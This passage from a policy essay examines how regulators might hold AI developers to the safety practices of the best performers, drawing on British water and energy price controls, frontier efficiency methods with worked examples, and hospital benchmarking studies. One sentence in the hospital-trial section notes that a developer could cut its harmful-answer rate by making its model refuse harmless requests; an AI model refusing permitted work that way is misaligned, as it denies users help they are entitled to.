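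Ofwat used the upper quartile in its 2024 review, and five companies took their cases to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA kept that benchmark, which its *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026) justifies as protecting customers from inefficiency without endangering the quality or resilience of services. However, it replaced Ofwat's models with new ones that made the same benchmark more demanding. Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026), a commentary by an economics consultancy, estimates that this cut modelled costs by about £550 million across the five companies, although increases elsewhere more than offset the cut.

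An upper-quartile target can therefore be mild or severe, depending largely on how the measurement is designed. For water supply it meant a cut of 6.5% in Ofwat's 2014 review but only 1.3% in 2024. The CMA's *Water PR24 References Provisional Determinations Volume 1* (2025) raised that to 5.6%, a figure that the authority later corrected on its case page, *Water PR24 price redeterminations* (2025), because it had printed the water and wastewater results the wrong way round. The main reason for the increase was energy prices, which had more than doubled. Ofwat's models did not account for them, so companies in general looked less efficient, and even an upper-quartile company seemed to do little better than the models predicted.

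Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, set a stricter benchmark than Ofwat. Oxera's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations* describes a benchmark for gas networks that rises from the 75th percentile to the 85th over three years. In its draft for the next gas price control, Ofgem proposed to keep the 85th percentile, as Oxera's *Ofgem RIIO-3 Draft Determinations* reports. Ofgem also chose the 85th percentile for local electricity networks. An earlier draft for those networks would have set a benchmark that none of them had achieved, according to Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations*. Ofgem avoided this by combining each network's results from different models before choosing the benchmark. The peer ceiling can be out of reach for a similar reason.

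German energy regulation protects companies from extreme results in another way. It sets a minimum efficiency score, and a network company that scores lower is given the minimum instead. This lets the regulator compare companies with the best performers while limiting the harm from an implausibly low score.

Some British regulators have used the top tenth. Ofwat cites examples from the regulation of Royal Mail's delivery offices, British Telecom and acute hospitals. A regulator with hundreds of comparators can use the top tenth without relying on any one of them, but with a dozen AI developers the top tenth is only the best performer.

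### What changes for AI safety

AI developers receive no equivalent of Shleifer's lump sum. British regulators let water companies recover efficient costs through customers' bills, and customers share the cost of any overspending. A developer that adopts an expensive precaution must absorb the cost or raise its prices and risk losing customers to rivals. If a regulator sets the level too high, the developer and its customers bear the full cost of the mistake. But a regulator can more easily let a developer lose money or withdraw a product than let a town lose its water supply.

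Safety practices also differ in who benefits. A water company in Shleifer's model keeps what it saves, so it finds the efficient cost without being told, but much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to outsiders, such as the people a cyberattack would have harmed. If c in the worked example is instead the harm that each unit of service does to outsiders, a firm that pays for none of this harm spends nothing on reducing it, leaves c at 10 and causes harm of 40. If a rule limits c to 8, harm and spending together come to 34. A limit of 6 lowers the total to 32, but a limit of 4 raises it to 34 again. The firm does only what the rule requires, so in this example a limit that is too weak by 2 is as wasteful as one that is too strict by 2.

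Safety targets often require a particular practice. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* advises regulators to use general measures that companies can affect, such as cost per kilowatt hour, which leaves companies free to decide how to improve. Narrower measures, such as the cost of maintaining power lines, restrict their choices. A rule that every developer must host evaluators in its offices is more restrictive still, because it specifies the method. A developer with a better way of exposing its decisions to outside scrutiny would get no credit for it unless the rule allowed equivalents.

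When a company either follows a practice or does not, "the top quarter" needs a definition. A reasonable one is to require a practice once a quarter of developers follow it, which would be three out of twelve. An average-based rule would require it once about half did. Under the top-quarter rule, employee-like access for evaluators would not yet be required if Anthropic is the only developer that provides it. The rule could require practices that several developers already share, such as publishing a safety framework.

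Ofwat uses the upper quartile to judge water companies' spending, but a separate inspectorate checks that their drinking water meets fixed legal standards. A company cannot excuse unsafe water by showing that three quarters of its peers do no better. Ofwat's caution about using the single best company as a benchmark is therefore weak evidence against holding AI developers to the best developer's standard on precautions that prevent severe harm, though it is better evidence about how far to trust a ranking.

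### The case for the single best

The best performer is a more suitable standard when the harm is severe. If each unit of harm in the worked example counts twice as much, a limit of 6 gives a total of 56, and the best firm's limit of 4 gives 50. The best firm's limit was too strict before, but now it is better than the looser one. A limit of 2 is better still, with the lowest total of 48.

Low copying costs have the same effect. If the spending needed to reach each level is halved and harm keeps its original weight, a limit of 6 gives a total of 28 and a limit of 4 gives 25. The first company to adopt a practice may have had to invent the method, test it and discard failed versions. Later adopters can skip much of that work if the leader publishes enough detail. A developer can adapt a rival's whistleblowing policy or a published list of dangerous scenarios fairly cheaply. Protection of model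 weights against a well-equipped attacker is harder to copy cheaply, because each company has to secure its own computers and staff.

If a leading developer publishes a cheap test that detects whether a model can help make a biological weapon, there is little reason to wait until three companies use it before expecting it of other developers. Regulators in other fields have sometimes set standards this way, for example by basing pollution limits on the best-performing plants.

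The best performer may also have plenty of room to improve. Utility regulators expect even the most efficient companies to become more productive, which they call the frontier shift. Ofwat set it at 1.1% a year in 2019 and 1% in 2024, and the CMA cut the 2024 figure to 0.7% for the companies that appealed. Regulators base these figures on productivity in other industries or the wider economy, so they do not depend on the leading water company. AI developers may have much more room to improve, since even the best safety framework scored so low.

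Another argument for aiming high is that regulators hear more complaints that a target is too strict than that it is too lenient. Ofwat received many claims that its allowances were too small in particular respects, but no company pointed out where an allowance was too generous. AI developers likewise have far more reason to report that a target is impractical than that it is too easy. The people who would benefit from a stricter target may not know that a regulator is setting a target at all.

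### The case for a lower level

The strongest reason to set a lower level is that the best score may be wrong. Between Ofwat's draft and final decisions in 2019, updated data and models moved Yorkshire Water's score from 0.86 to 0.93. Wessex Water had looked broadly efficient in earlier reviews, but Ofwat, using its 2024 models, rated it 30% inefficient at supplying water. The CMA's provisional models brought its score back close to the earlier ones. Those regulators were comparing spending and had years of standardised accounts, whereas AI safety scores rest on public documents and short runs of tests.

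Luck affects the top of a ranking most. Suppose that 12 developers are equally good and that scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 8 points too high and the third highest about 4 points too high. A regulator that used the highest score would be asking every company to match a result produced by luck. Using the third highest would halve the error but set a weaker target if the leader really is better. Measuring the leader again is often better than lowering the target, especially if the test is cheap to repeat.

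Hidden differences are harder to deal with because repeated measurement does not remove them. If Portsmouth Water has an advantage that the models do not account for, it will come first every time. To guard against this, Ofwat checked which other companies met its benchmark. The four companies at or above it in water included both small and large ones, at different stages of their investment programmes, which made it less likely that one peculiarity explained their results. An AI regulator could make a similar check. A practice shared by a large developer and a small one, or by a business supplier and a consumer company, is safer to require of everyone than one found only at the richest developer.

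A high target can also draw resources away from things that nobody measures. Northumbrian Water argued that repeated use of the upper quartile could drive allowances steadily down, especially if the models did not capture the cost of maintaining pipes and treatment works. The CMA rejected the claim that its own decision created a material risk to critical investment, but acknowledged a lack of robust evidence about the condition of those assets. The Independent Water Commission, a government-commissioned review, concluded in 2025 that benchmarking was necessary but that relying on it too heavily had led to poor results. A developer under pressure to match the best score on one test could similarly move researchers away from risks that the test does not cover.

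These objections apply more strongly to fining developers for falling short of the best performer than to asking them to explain why they do. A regulator could ask every developer that falls short for an explanation, but penalise only those below a level that several companies have reached.

### Time to catch up

A regulator can also give companies time to reach a high target instead of lowering it. Ofgem set a three-year path from the 75th to the 85th percentile to give less efficient networks longer to improve.

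The CMA considered a similar path for water companies in 2025 and provisionally decided against it. It reasoned that customers should not have to pay the full costs of companies it had identified as inefficient. It was also more confident in its new models than in Ofwat's, and it had eased other parts of the settlement.

In AI safety, outsiders remain exposed to the risk while a company catches up. Over three years, a frontier AI developer may release several generations of models before the full requirement applies. The time allowed should depend on what a company has to do. It can publish a policy within weeks, but hiring a security team and rebuilding its systems may take a year or more.

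Where a practice takes that long, a regulator can set interim requirements. For example, a developer that is still building strong protection for its model weights could limit how many employees have access to them, or delay training a more dangerous model until the protection is ready. This gives the developer time to do the work without leaving the public fully exposed.

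## Adjusting for differences between companies

A developer that falls short of a target can object that it differs from the companies whose performance the target was based on. It may be smaller, recruit in a tougher labour market or be subject to different laws. Shleifer's model can account for such differences if the regulator can observe them, so utility regulators collect data on each company's circumstances and estimate what an efficient company would achieve in the same position. This works fairly well for water companies, but a dozen AI developers are too few for reliable estimates, so a regulator needs a simpler way to decide which objections to accept.

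### Two ways to estimate an efficiency frontier

Data envelopment analysis draws the tightest boundary that encloses every observed firm. An analyst who uses it assumes that any mixture of real firms is also possible, and that a firm can always spend more without getting a worse result. Beyond that, the analyst needs no formula for how spending turns into results. For a firm that spends x₀ and achieves y₀, the calculation finds the smallest share θ of its spending at which some mixture of the observed firms does at least as well:

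minimise θ, where Σλⱼxⱼ ≤ θx₀, Σλⱼyⱼ ≥ y₀, Σλⱼ = 1 and every λⱼ ≥ 0

Each λⱼ is the weight of firm j in the mixture. If a firm has θ = 1, no mixture matches its result for less money. A firm with θ = 0.8 could apparently have achieved the same result with 80% of its spending.

This method has no term for luck, so it counts any distance from the boundary as inefficiency. *Improving public hospital efficiency and fiscal space implications*, a study of hospitals in Mauritius, gives epidemics and strikes that leave a hospital short of resources as examples of bad luck.

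Stochastic frontier analysis does allow for luck, but it requires more assumptions. The analyst fits an equation to the firms' costs, C:

ln C = f(outputs, input prices, circumstances) + v + u

The function f gives the lowest cost at which a firm in those circumstances could produce those outputs, and the analyst has to choose its general form. The noise term v covers luck and measurement error and can be positive or negative. The inefficiency term u is never negative, because inefficiency can't lower a firm's costs. If u is 0.2, the firm's costs are about 22% above the frontier.

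The analyst can observe only the sum of v and u, and so must assume a shape for each to separate them, often a bell curve for v and the upper half of a bell curve for u. A long tail of firms with unusually high costs then suggests inefficiency, while a symmetrical spread suggests noise. In a small sample, the tail can fall on the wrong side by chance, and the estimated inefficiency is then zero.

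Suppose a firm's costs are 35% above the frontier, a gap of 0.30 in logarithms. If noise (v) and inefficiency (u) both have a scale of 0.2, the best estimate is that about 0.19 of the gap is due to inefficiency and the rest to luck. If the noise is half as large, the amount due to inefficiency rises to about 0.24. The firm's estimated inefficiency therefore depends on how noisy the other firms' results are.

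### An example with four developers

Here are four imaginary developers, with their annual spending on safety and a safety score out of 100:

| Developer | Spending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20m | 80 |
| B | $50m | 95 |
| C | $40m | 80 |
| D | $60m | 90 |

Data envelopment analysis puts A and B on the boundary. C gets the same score as A for twice the money, so its efficiency is 20/40, or 0.50. No other developer has D's score of 90, so the method compares D with a mixture of one third A and two thirds B, which would have the same score and cost $40 million. D's efficiency is therefore 40/60, or 0.67.

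These figures assume variable returns to scale, so the analyst compares each developer only with real companies and mixtures of them. Under constant returns, the analyst could also scale A up, and B's efficiency would fall from 1.00 to 0.48. But doubling A would imply a score of 160 for $40 million, and the maximum score is 100.

Suppose C objects that A is not comparable because A belongs to a large technology group that provides its computer security for free. A regulator that accepts the objection could remove A from the comparison. If the regulator knows what the security is worth, say $15 million, it could instead add that amount to A's spending.

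| Treatment of A | C's efficiency | D's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Use its reported spending | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Add $15m for security | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Remove it | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Removing A moves C from the least efficient of the four to fully efficient, although C has changed nothing. C then spends less than any other remaining company, so no mixture of B and D can match its low spending. The result depends on how the dispute over A is settled, and the calculation can't help with that.

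A safety regulator aims for better safety rather than smaller budgets, so it would also want to ask how high a developer could score for what it spends. With all four developers included, the highest score that seems possible at C's spending of $40 million is 90, and C achieves 89% of that. D achieves 95% of what seems possible, because B scores 95 for less money. Removing A still raises C to 100%, but it doesn't change D's result, because B alone is enough to show D's shortfall.

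### Too few developers, too many criteria

Real comparisons involve many more criteria than this example but not many more companies. SaferAI's study scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would cover "only about 5-15 providers", according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

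Under data envelopment analysis with variable returns, a company that has the highest score on even one criterion counts as fully efficient, because no mixture of the others can equal it there. Suppose 12 developers were equally likely to lead on each criterion, with no ties and no correlation between criteria. Each developer would have a 58% chance of leading on at least one of 10 criteria, and with 65 criteria the chance would be over 99%. Real scores are correlated, since a company with good risk governance often does well elsewhere, but nearly every company would still look efficient at something. A common rule of thumb asks for at least three firms for every input and output. Comparing companies on spending and 65 criteria would therefore take 198 developers, while 12 would be enough for spending and three criteria.

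Stochastic frontier analysis would work no better, because an analyst would have to estimate the effect of each circumstance, and the spread of both the noise and the inefficiency, from a dozen observations. The analyst also couldn't tell from the scores which circumstances make a practice easier, because the richest developers often have the most staff, the most users and the most capable models.

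Water regulators partly avoid the problem by using many years of accounts. The CMA's *Base Costs Modelling* (2025), a working paper from the last round of appeals, uses 12 years of data, which gives roughly 200 observations from 16 or 17 companies. Even so, small changes in the data, or in the order in which the analysts listed the possible cost drivers, could change which drivers its first models selected and how much money a company received. The CMA then switched to a different algorithm, merged some closely related measures into single indices and re-ran the models on many resampled versions of the data. AI safety has no comparable run of data, since even the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed most of its indicators in its latest edition.

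Including more companies in the comparison would not help much either. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. An analyst would then have more companies to compare, but many would be well behind the leaders, and the regulator would still have only a handful of comparators for the most dangerous models.

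*Exploring hospital efficiency within and between Italian regions* explains that data envelopment analysis is inappropriate when data are noisy, while stochastic frontier analysis may be inappropriate when firms work in different ways. Both problems arise with AI developers.

### Newhouse's critique

Health economists had a similar argument in the 1990s, with far more hospitals to compare than there are AI developers. In *Frontier estimation*, Newhouse (1994) was sceptical about how useful frontier methods were for health economics, mainly because hospitals' output is so hard to measure. He wrote that the methods work best when the product is "homogeneous and uni-dimensional, for example kilowatt-hours". Hospitals treat many kinds of patients, and the quality of their care varies.

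One of his analogies, which the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, comes from air travel. First-class passengers get wider seats, better food and more attention from the crew. An analyst who measures an airline's output by counting passengers will record the cost of these extras as inefficiency, although people willingly pay for them. Similarly, if an AI developer spends heavily on a risk that the index does not cover, the extra spending will look like waste.

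Newhouse also pointed out that studies often leave out important inputs. American hospitals rely on doctors who have the right to admit patients but are not on the payroll, so their work doesn't appear in the hospital's labour costs. The free security in the four-developer example is a similar missing input. Adjustments for how ill patients are can miss large differences within a single diagnosis, and there is no obviously right way to combine results for different diseases into one score for a hospital.

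He also worried about errors at the boundary. If A in the example misreports its spending, the boundary moves and the measured efficiency of C and D changes too, whereas an error by C affects only C's own measured efficiency. The records of the companies that look best therefore need the closest checking.

Newhouse (1998), in *Reimbursement under uncertainty*, a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that because the prospects for identifying efficient hospitals in this way "are not good", a hospital's payment should depend partly on its own costs and not only on a rate fixed in advance. The CMA does something similar when it makes customers pay part of a water company's overspend.

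Other economists defended the methods. Zuckerman, Hadley and Iezzoni (1994) tried to meet the objection about output by including direct measures of illness severity, quality and patient outcomes. Their paper, *Measuring hospital efficiency with frontier cost functions*, appeared in the same journal issue as Newhouse's critique. They estimated that inefficiency accounted for 13.6% of hospital costs, and the figure held up when they changed the model. Dor argued in the same year that frontier methods made models of hospitals more realistic by allowing for hospitals that do not minimise their costs.

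Twenty years later, Ferrier reviewed the debate in *The "usefulness" of stochastic frontier analysis for health care* (2014). Statistical methods had improved much more than the measurement of output. Analysts could now, for example, sort hospitals into classes and give each class its own frontier, instead of assuming that one equation fits all of them. But a survey of 265 studies of healthcare efficiency found that few controlled for quality, so a hospital that looked efficient might have been providing worse care. Ferrier noted that utility regulators used frontier methods but that health officials rarely did, partly because they doubted the results.

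*How reliable are hospital efficiency estimates?* (Folland and Hofler, 2001) found that the efficiency rankings of hospitals changed substantially between versions of stochastic frontier analysis that were all acceptable by the standards of the field. The versions differed in whether they analysed all hospitals together or in separate groups, which form of equation they used and how they measured the cost of capital. Average inefficiency stayed about the same. Comparisons between groups of hospitals were more robust than the rankings, and showed little or no difference between, for instance, non-profit and for-profit hospitals, or urban and rural ones.

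Different methods can also give different results. In *Alternative methods to examine hospital efficiency*, Jacobs (2001) applied both frontier methods to the data behind three cost indices that the British health department used to compare hospitals. She concluded that the methods might be measuring different aspects of efficiency. Nedelea and Fannin (2012) report that Jacobs and a study of American hospitals found significant differences between the two methods' results, but that a Finnish study found similar results.

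The evidence supports using these methods to test whether one kind of organisation generally does better than another, but gives much less support for using them to rank individual organisations. A regulator would need such a ranking to require one developer to match another. AI developers' output is at least as hard to measure as hospitals', and there are far fewer AI developers than hospitals.

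### Comparing without a frontier

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by comparing one practice at a time. Ferrier suggested something similar for hospitals, which are so complex that a score for a whole hospital is hard to act on. He cited a study that assessed how efficiently Portuguese hospitals used three diagnostic technologies, rather than their overall efficiency. A regulator could similarly compare how quickly AI developers fix flaws that outside testers report, or what their evaluators can see. Only a few of a developer's circumstances are likely to matter to any single practice, and hardly any matter to publishing a whistleblowing policy.

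The regulator can then compare small groups of developers that are alike in those few circumstances, and the groups can differ by practice. Anthropic and OpenAI are a reasonable pair for comparing the use of embedded evaluators, because both have unreleased models and plenty of staff whom evaluators could question. For protecting model weights from theft, the group might be the companies whose models would be most useful to a hostile government. Two or three companies are too few to support an efficiency score, but comparing them can show that one does something the others don't, and the others can then explain why they don't.

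Sometimes a regulator can test whether a claimed difference matters. A study of electricity generation by Preetum Domah, summarised in Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Principles of Using Efficiency Measures for Yardstick Regulation*, found no significant difference in efficiency between island and non-island utilities, even though small islands cannot share the advantages of a large grid. The study suggested that regulators could use mainland companies as comparators. If small AI developers say that they are too small for a practice, the regulator can look for a small developer that follows it. The others need a more specific explanation if the regulator finds one. If it finds none, the claim may be right, or small developers may not have tried the practice.

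A regulator can review the remaining differences case by case. The developer names the circumstance that sets it apart, explains how this makes the practice harder and supplies evidence. The regulator then decides and publishes its reasons, as far as confidentiality allows, so that later claimants know what to expect. This would be slow in an industry with thousands of firms, but it is practical with a dozen developers, which are too few for reliable statistics. Case review depends heavily on judgement, and the regulator needs a rule for which differences should count.

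### What a company can and cannot control

Utility regulators adjust for factors outside a company's control but not for management's choices. Adjusting for a choice would excuse what the comparison is meant to reveal. For example, if a regulator adjusted AI developers' safety scores for the number of safety staff they employ, a developer would face a lower target because it had hired very few.

For water companies, the main adjustments concern geography and scale. Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) lists company size, population density and the complexity of water treatment. A company that serves scattered villages needs more pipe for each household than one that serves a town, and its managers cannot control where their customers live. The CMA's models also control for input prices. They use regional wages instead of what each company pays its own staff, because a company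 can choose to pay more than the going rate, which it does not set.

The CMA treats what remains after these controls as a measure of relative efficiency, but the remainder also includes the effects of any circumstances the model misses. When the CMA used its models to estimate changes in productivity, its *Final decision volume 6* (2026) warned against reading too much into results for single companies, because the estimates mixed genuine changes with the effects of unobserved cost drivers.

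A company that thinks the models omit something can submit a special claim. It has to show that unusual circumstances make its efficient costs higher than those of its peers. Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances common issues* says the regulator made adjustments of £3.9 billion to its benchmarks in the 2024 review, compared with £0.3 billion in 2019. Some applied to the whole sector and others to individual companies.

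Many of the claims depend on whether a real difference affects costs in a way that the models do not already cover. Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims* describes two such claims from Southern Water, which serves part of the south coast of England. The company wanted more money because wages in its region are high. Ofwat replied that density already explained regional wage differences well enough, so a further allowance would partly pay for the same thing twice. Southern also said that serving a large coastal population raised its costs, but Ofwat found the evidence inconclusive on whether coastal sewage works cost more to run than inland ones.

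Anglian Water, one of the leaders in limiting leaks, argued that leaders need a larger allowance because each further reduction costs more than the last. The CMA had accepted this reasoning in the appeals that followed the 2019 review, when there was little data on the subject. Ofwat then collected more data and found that Bristol Water and SES Water had similarly low leakage per property but spent less on it. Ofwat also countered the claim with Anglian's own evidence that initial leakage levels were "largely outside of company control" because they depend on regional characteristics. If so, some of Anglian's lead may come from favourable conditions, and a company with worse soil or more difficult weather might have to spend more than Anglian to do as well.

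Regulators should adjust for the leader's circumstances as well as those of the companies behind it. If a developer reports few incidents of misuse, a regulator should find out whether its safeguards are good or its models attract few attackers, because only good safeguards would give other developers something to copy.

Control is often a matter of degree. Ofwat lists rainfall, soil type, pipe material and the number of homes with water meters among the influences on leakage, and says that most of these are outside management's control. Managers can't change the rainfall, but earlier managers chose the pipes and present ones can replace them, although it may take decades. A regulator that makes a permanent allowance for old pipes gives the company less reason to replace them. A temporary allowance that shrinks as the company has time to act avoids this.

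Companies and regulators also have opposite interests in these disputes. Companies have complained that Ofwat demands too much proof and so rejects most of their claims. The consumer body CCW points out that past appeals have usually favoured the companies. Appeals after the 2019 review raised allowed costs by £400 million, or 3%, for the four companies involved, and Bristol Water gained 3% and 4% from two earlier appeals. Ofwat may have been too strict, or companies may appeal mainly when they expect to win.

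The rule is easy to apply to some differences between AI developers. A developer chooses how many people work on safety, how often it releases models and how long it tests them first, but not its country's privacy laws or which chips foreign governments allow it to buy. If it releases a model every two months, it can't use the short testing time to justify a lower standard of testing. It is harder to say whether open release is the same kind of choice.

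A company's size is difficult to classify as either a circumstance or a choice. A start-up can't help having less money than Google, but it chose to build a model that needs expensive precautions. The EU Code makes a limited allowance for small and medium-sized companies by providing for simpler ways to comply, which may include exemptions from some reporting commitments.

A water company that wins an allowance gets more money to deliver the same service, but a regulator that lowers an AI developer's target usually accepts more risk to other people. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company built it. For precautions against severe harm, an allowance should therefore change only how a developer meets the standard. A small developer might share an evaluation team with others or file shorter reports, while meeting the same limit on what its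 model may do.

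## What happened when hospitals were held to the best hospitals

It is too early to tell whether one AI company's safety practice works at the others, because there are only a dozen developers and their practices are mostly a few years old. Hospitals provide a better test because there are thousands of them, they record deaths and infections, and researchers and health officials have spent decades trying to get ordinary hospitals to do what the best ones do. The results have been mixed, and the same practice has sometimes worked in one place and made no measurable difference in another.

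### A target taken from the top performers

In *Identifying achievable benchmarks of care* (1998), Kiefe, Weissman and colleagues objected that healthcare benchmarks usually came from subjective judgement, so nobody knew whether they were achievable. Their alternative is the average performance of the best doctors who together treat at least 10% of the patients. For a practice such as vaccinating diabetic patients against flu, an analyst counts each doctor's eligible patients, d, and the number vaccinated, x, and ranks the doctors by an adjusted score:

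(x + 1) / (d + 2)

The analyst then selects doctors from the top of the ranking down until their patients make up at least 10% of all eligible patients. The benchmark is the share of those patients who were vaccinated.

The adjustment makes it harder for a doctor with very few patients to set the target by luck. Suppose there are 400 patients, so the chosen doctors together need at least 40. Doctor A vaccinated both of her two patients, doctor B vaccinated 27 of 30 and doctor C 17 of 20. A has a perfect record, but her adjusted score is 0.75, below B's 0.88 and C's 0.82. If no other doctor scores higher than C, the analyst stops at B and C, who have 50 patients between them. They vaccinated 44, so the benchmark is 88%.

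Kiefe and colleagues tested this target in *Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback* (2001), a randomised trial with 70 doctors in Alabama and 2,978 of their Medicare patients with diabetes. All the doctors received feedback on their own records, and half also saw the benchmarks. Flu vaccination rose from 40% to 58% among patients of the doctors who saw the benchmarks, and from 40% to 46% among the other doctors' patients. Foot examinations and tests of long-term glucose control also improved more in the benchmark group. For two other blood tests, the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the doctors' characteristics.

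Both groups received feedback, so the trial is good evidence that showing people what their best-performing peers achieve can change what they do. But it measured whether doctors gave the recommended care, not whether patients became healthier. *Quality improvements of healthcare trajectories by learning from aggregated patient-reported outcomes*, a review of studies that used patients' own reports of their health, found four that measured the impact of benchmarking, and none of them showed a clinical effect.

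In a later trial in Ontario, researchers randomly assigned groups of nursing homes, with 267 doctors, to one of two reports. One compared each doctor's prescribing with that of the top quarter of their peers, and the other compared it with the provincial median. *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* (2023) gives the main lesson in its title, since the choice of target matters little to a doctor who ignores the report.

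The trial's protocol, *Testing feedback message framing and comparators to address prescribing of high-risk medications*, explains why the trial did not use the top tenth. The agency that sent the reports feared that doctors trying to reach such a low level of prescribing would stop drugs their patients needed. A similar problem could arise if a regulator asked every AI developer to match the lowest rate of harmful answers, since a developer can lower its rate by making its model refuse harmless requests too.

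Kiefe's method would protect less against luck in AI than it does in medicine, because there are so few developers that the top performer might have more than 10% of all users by itself.

### Faster treatment for heart attacks

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot blocks an artery and heart muscle dies until doctors reopen the artery, usually by inflating a small balloon inside it. The time from the patient's arrival to this treatment is called the door-to-balloon time, and American guidelines called for keeping it within 90 minutes. In 2005, fewer than half of American hospitals had a median time that short, according to *Contemporary evidence*, a study of hospitals' practices at the start of a national campaign.

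To learn what the fast hospitals did differently, Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of them, then surveyed 365 hospitals about 28 possible strategies and compared the answers with treatment times. They reported in 2006 that six of the strategies were associated with significantly faster treatment. The largest difference, about 19 minutes, was between hospitals that expected the treatment team to arrive within 20 minutes of being paged and those that allowed more than 30. Few hospitals used most of these six strategies, although the strategies required little new technology.

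The American College of Cardiology launched a campaign that year, the Door-to-Balloon Alliance, to spread what the researchers had found. *Research in action* describes how it worked. Thirty-eight professional associations and agencies backed a single goal, to treat 75% of patients within 90 minutes. Each hospital's chief executive committed to reducing its times, and the campaign provided a toolkit, webinars, workshops and an online community. More than 900 hospitals joined. American Medical News (2010) published the share of them using each strategy when they joined and at a follow-up in 2008:

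| Strategy | Time difference in Bradley's study | Use on joining | Use at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors summon the treatment team themselves | 8 minutes | 52% | 60% |
| One phone call alerts the whole team | 14 minutes | 31% | 37% |
| The hospital summons the team while the patient is still on the way | 15 minutes | 33% | 41% |

Treatment times fell much more than these modest changes would suggest. A study of about 300,000 patients, summarised by California Healthline (2011), found that the median fell from 96 minutes in 2005 to 64 in 2010, and the share treated within 90 minutes rose from 44% to 91%. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Reflects Achievements of ACC's Door-to-Balloon Campaign* (2011) presented this as evidence that its campaign had succeeded. But Cardiovascular Business (2011) reported that the researchers said no single activity explained the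 improvement. The campaign had also opened its materials to every hospital, so there was no comparison group without access to them.

Faster treatment did not lead to fewer deaths overall. CTSNet's *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI* summarises a study of nearly 97,000 admissions between 2005 and 2009, in which the average time fell from 83 to 67 minutes. The death rate went from 4.8% to 4.7%, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015), in *Relation Between Door-to-Balloon Times and Mortality After Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, suggested that the mix of patients receiving the treatment had changed, which could hide a real benefit. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, agrees that faster treatment helps individual patients, but notes that time in hospital is only part of the delay, since many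 patients wait at home before calling for help.

The hospitals had copied the leaders' speed, but speed was only one influence on survival. AI developers could have the same problem with a measure such as how quickly they fix flaws that outsiders report. They could all match the fastest company and still reduce harm only a little if attackers mostly use flaws that nobody has reported.

### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

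A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein near the heart, often to deliver drugs in intensive care. Bacteria can enter the blood through it and cause infections that can kill. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reduced these infections at their own hospital, then took their method across Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan.

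The programme promoted five procedures: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing central lines that patients no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies on a single cart and gave staff a checklist. Except in emergencies, staff stopped a colleague who skipped a step. Each unit regularly received figures on its infections. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 43 stocked it in their central-line carts.

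The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. The study had no control group, 48 of the 103 units provided no data from before the programme, and the researchers did not observe whether staff followed the procedures. But infection-control specialists who did not work for the units counted the infections, and the result held among units with complete data.

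Other hospitals have since had similar success. A randomised trial outside Michigan found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the existing trend. In Spain, 192 intensive care units adopted a related programme in 2009 and halved the risk of infection in 18 months, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*.

England's version, Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011, and nearly every intensive care unit in the country took part. In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 days to 1.48, almost exactly what Michigan had achieved. But the improvement seems to have been happening anyway, which a simple before-and-after study would not have shown. The units joined in stages, and each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had caught before entering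 intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, looked for the reasons. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 units and interviewed 98 staff. One of the four researchers had been the programme's senior clinical lead. Of the 19 units, 17 took part in the programme. It transformed one, reinforced existing efforts in five, and changed little in the other 11.

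This was in large part because English hospitals had less to learn. The procedures had been government policy since 2007, and infections were already half as common as they had been in Michigan. One consultant said the only new requirement for his unit was basically to wear a hat. Staff in another unit crossed out "Matching" on a programme file and wrote "Exceeding".

The English programme also left out much of what may have made the Michigan programme work. Staff from the Michigan units met every six months and kept in touch by phone, whereas the English units met for two training events and then not again. A government agency ran the programme, and some doctors saw it as one more order from above. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should go through the checklist while inserting a line, and only two consistently did so. A junior doctor described inserting lines with no protection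 except gloves because a senior doctor insisted.

In the unit that changed most, staff learned from the new figures that their infection rate was far higher than anyone had realised. A young consultant brought doctors and nurses together to reduce it. Nurses watched each insertion and could interrupt, and the senior doctors made a point of being watched too. Elsewhere, doctors dismissed high rates as bad data or took low ones as proof that nothing needed to change. Low rates were not always reliable, because a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. In a check of 17 units, the number of blood cultures, which detect these infections, ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days.

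The five procedures may still have worked in England. Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept that they are effective, and note that the comparison may understate what the programme added, because units waiting to join could already read its materials. Michigan's success was also one of the pressures on English hospitals to improve. A leader's example can therefore spread without a formal programme, but its effect is then very hard to measure.

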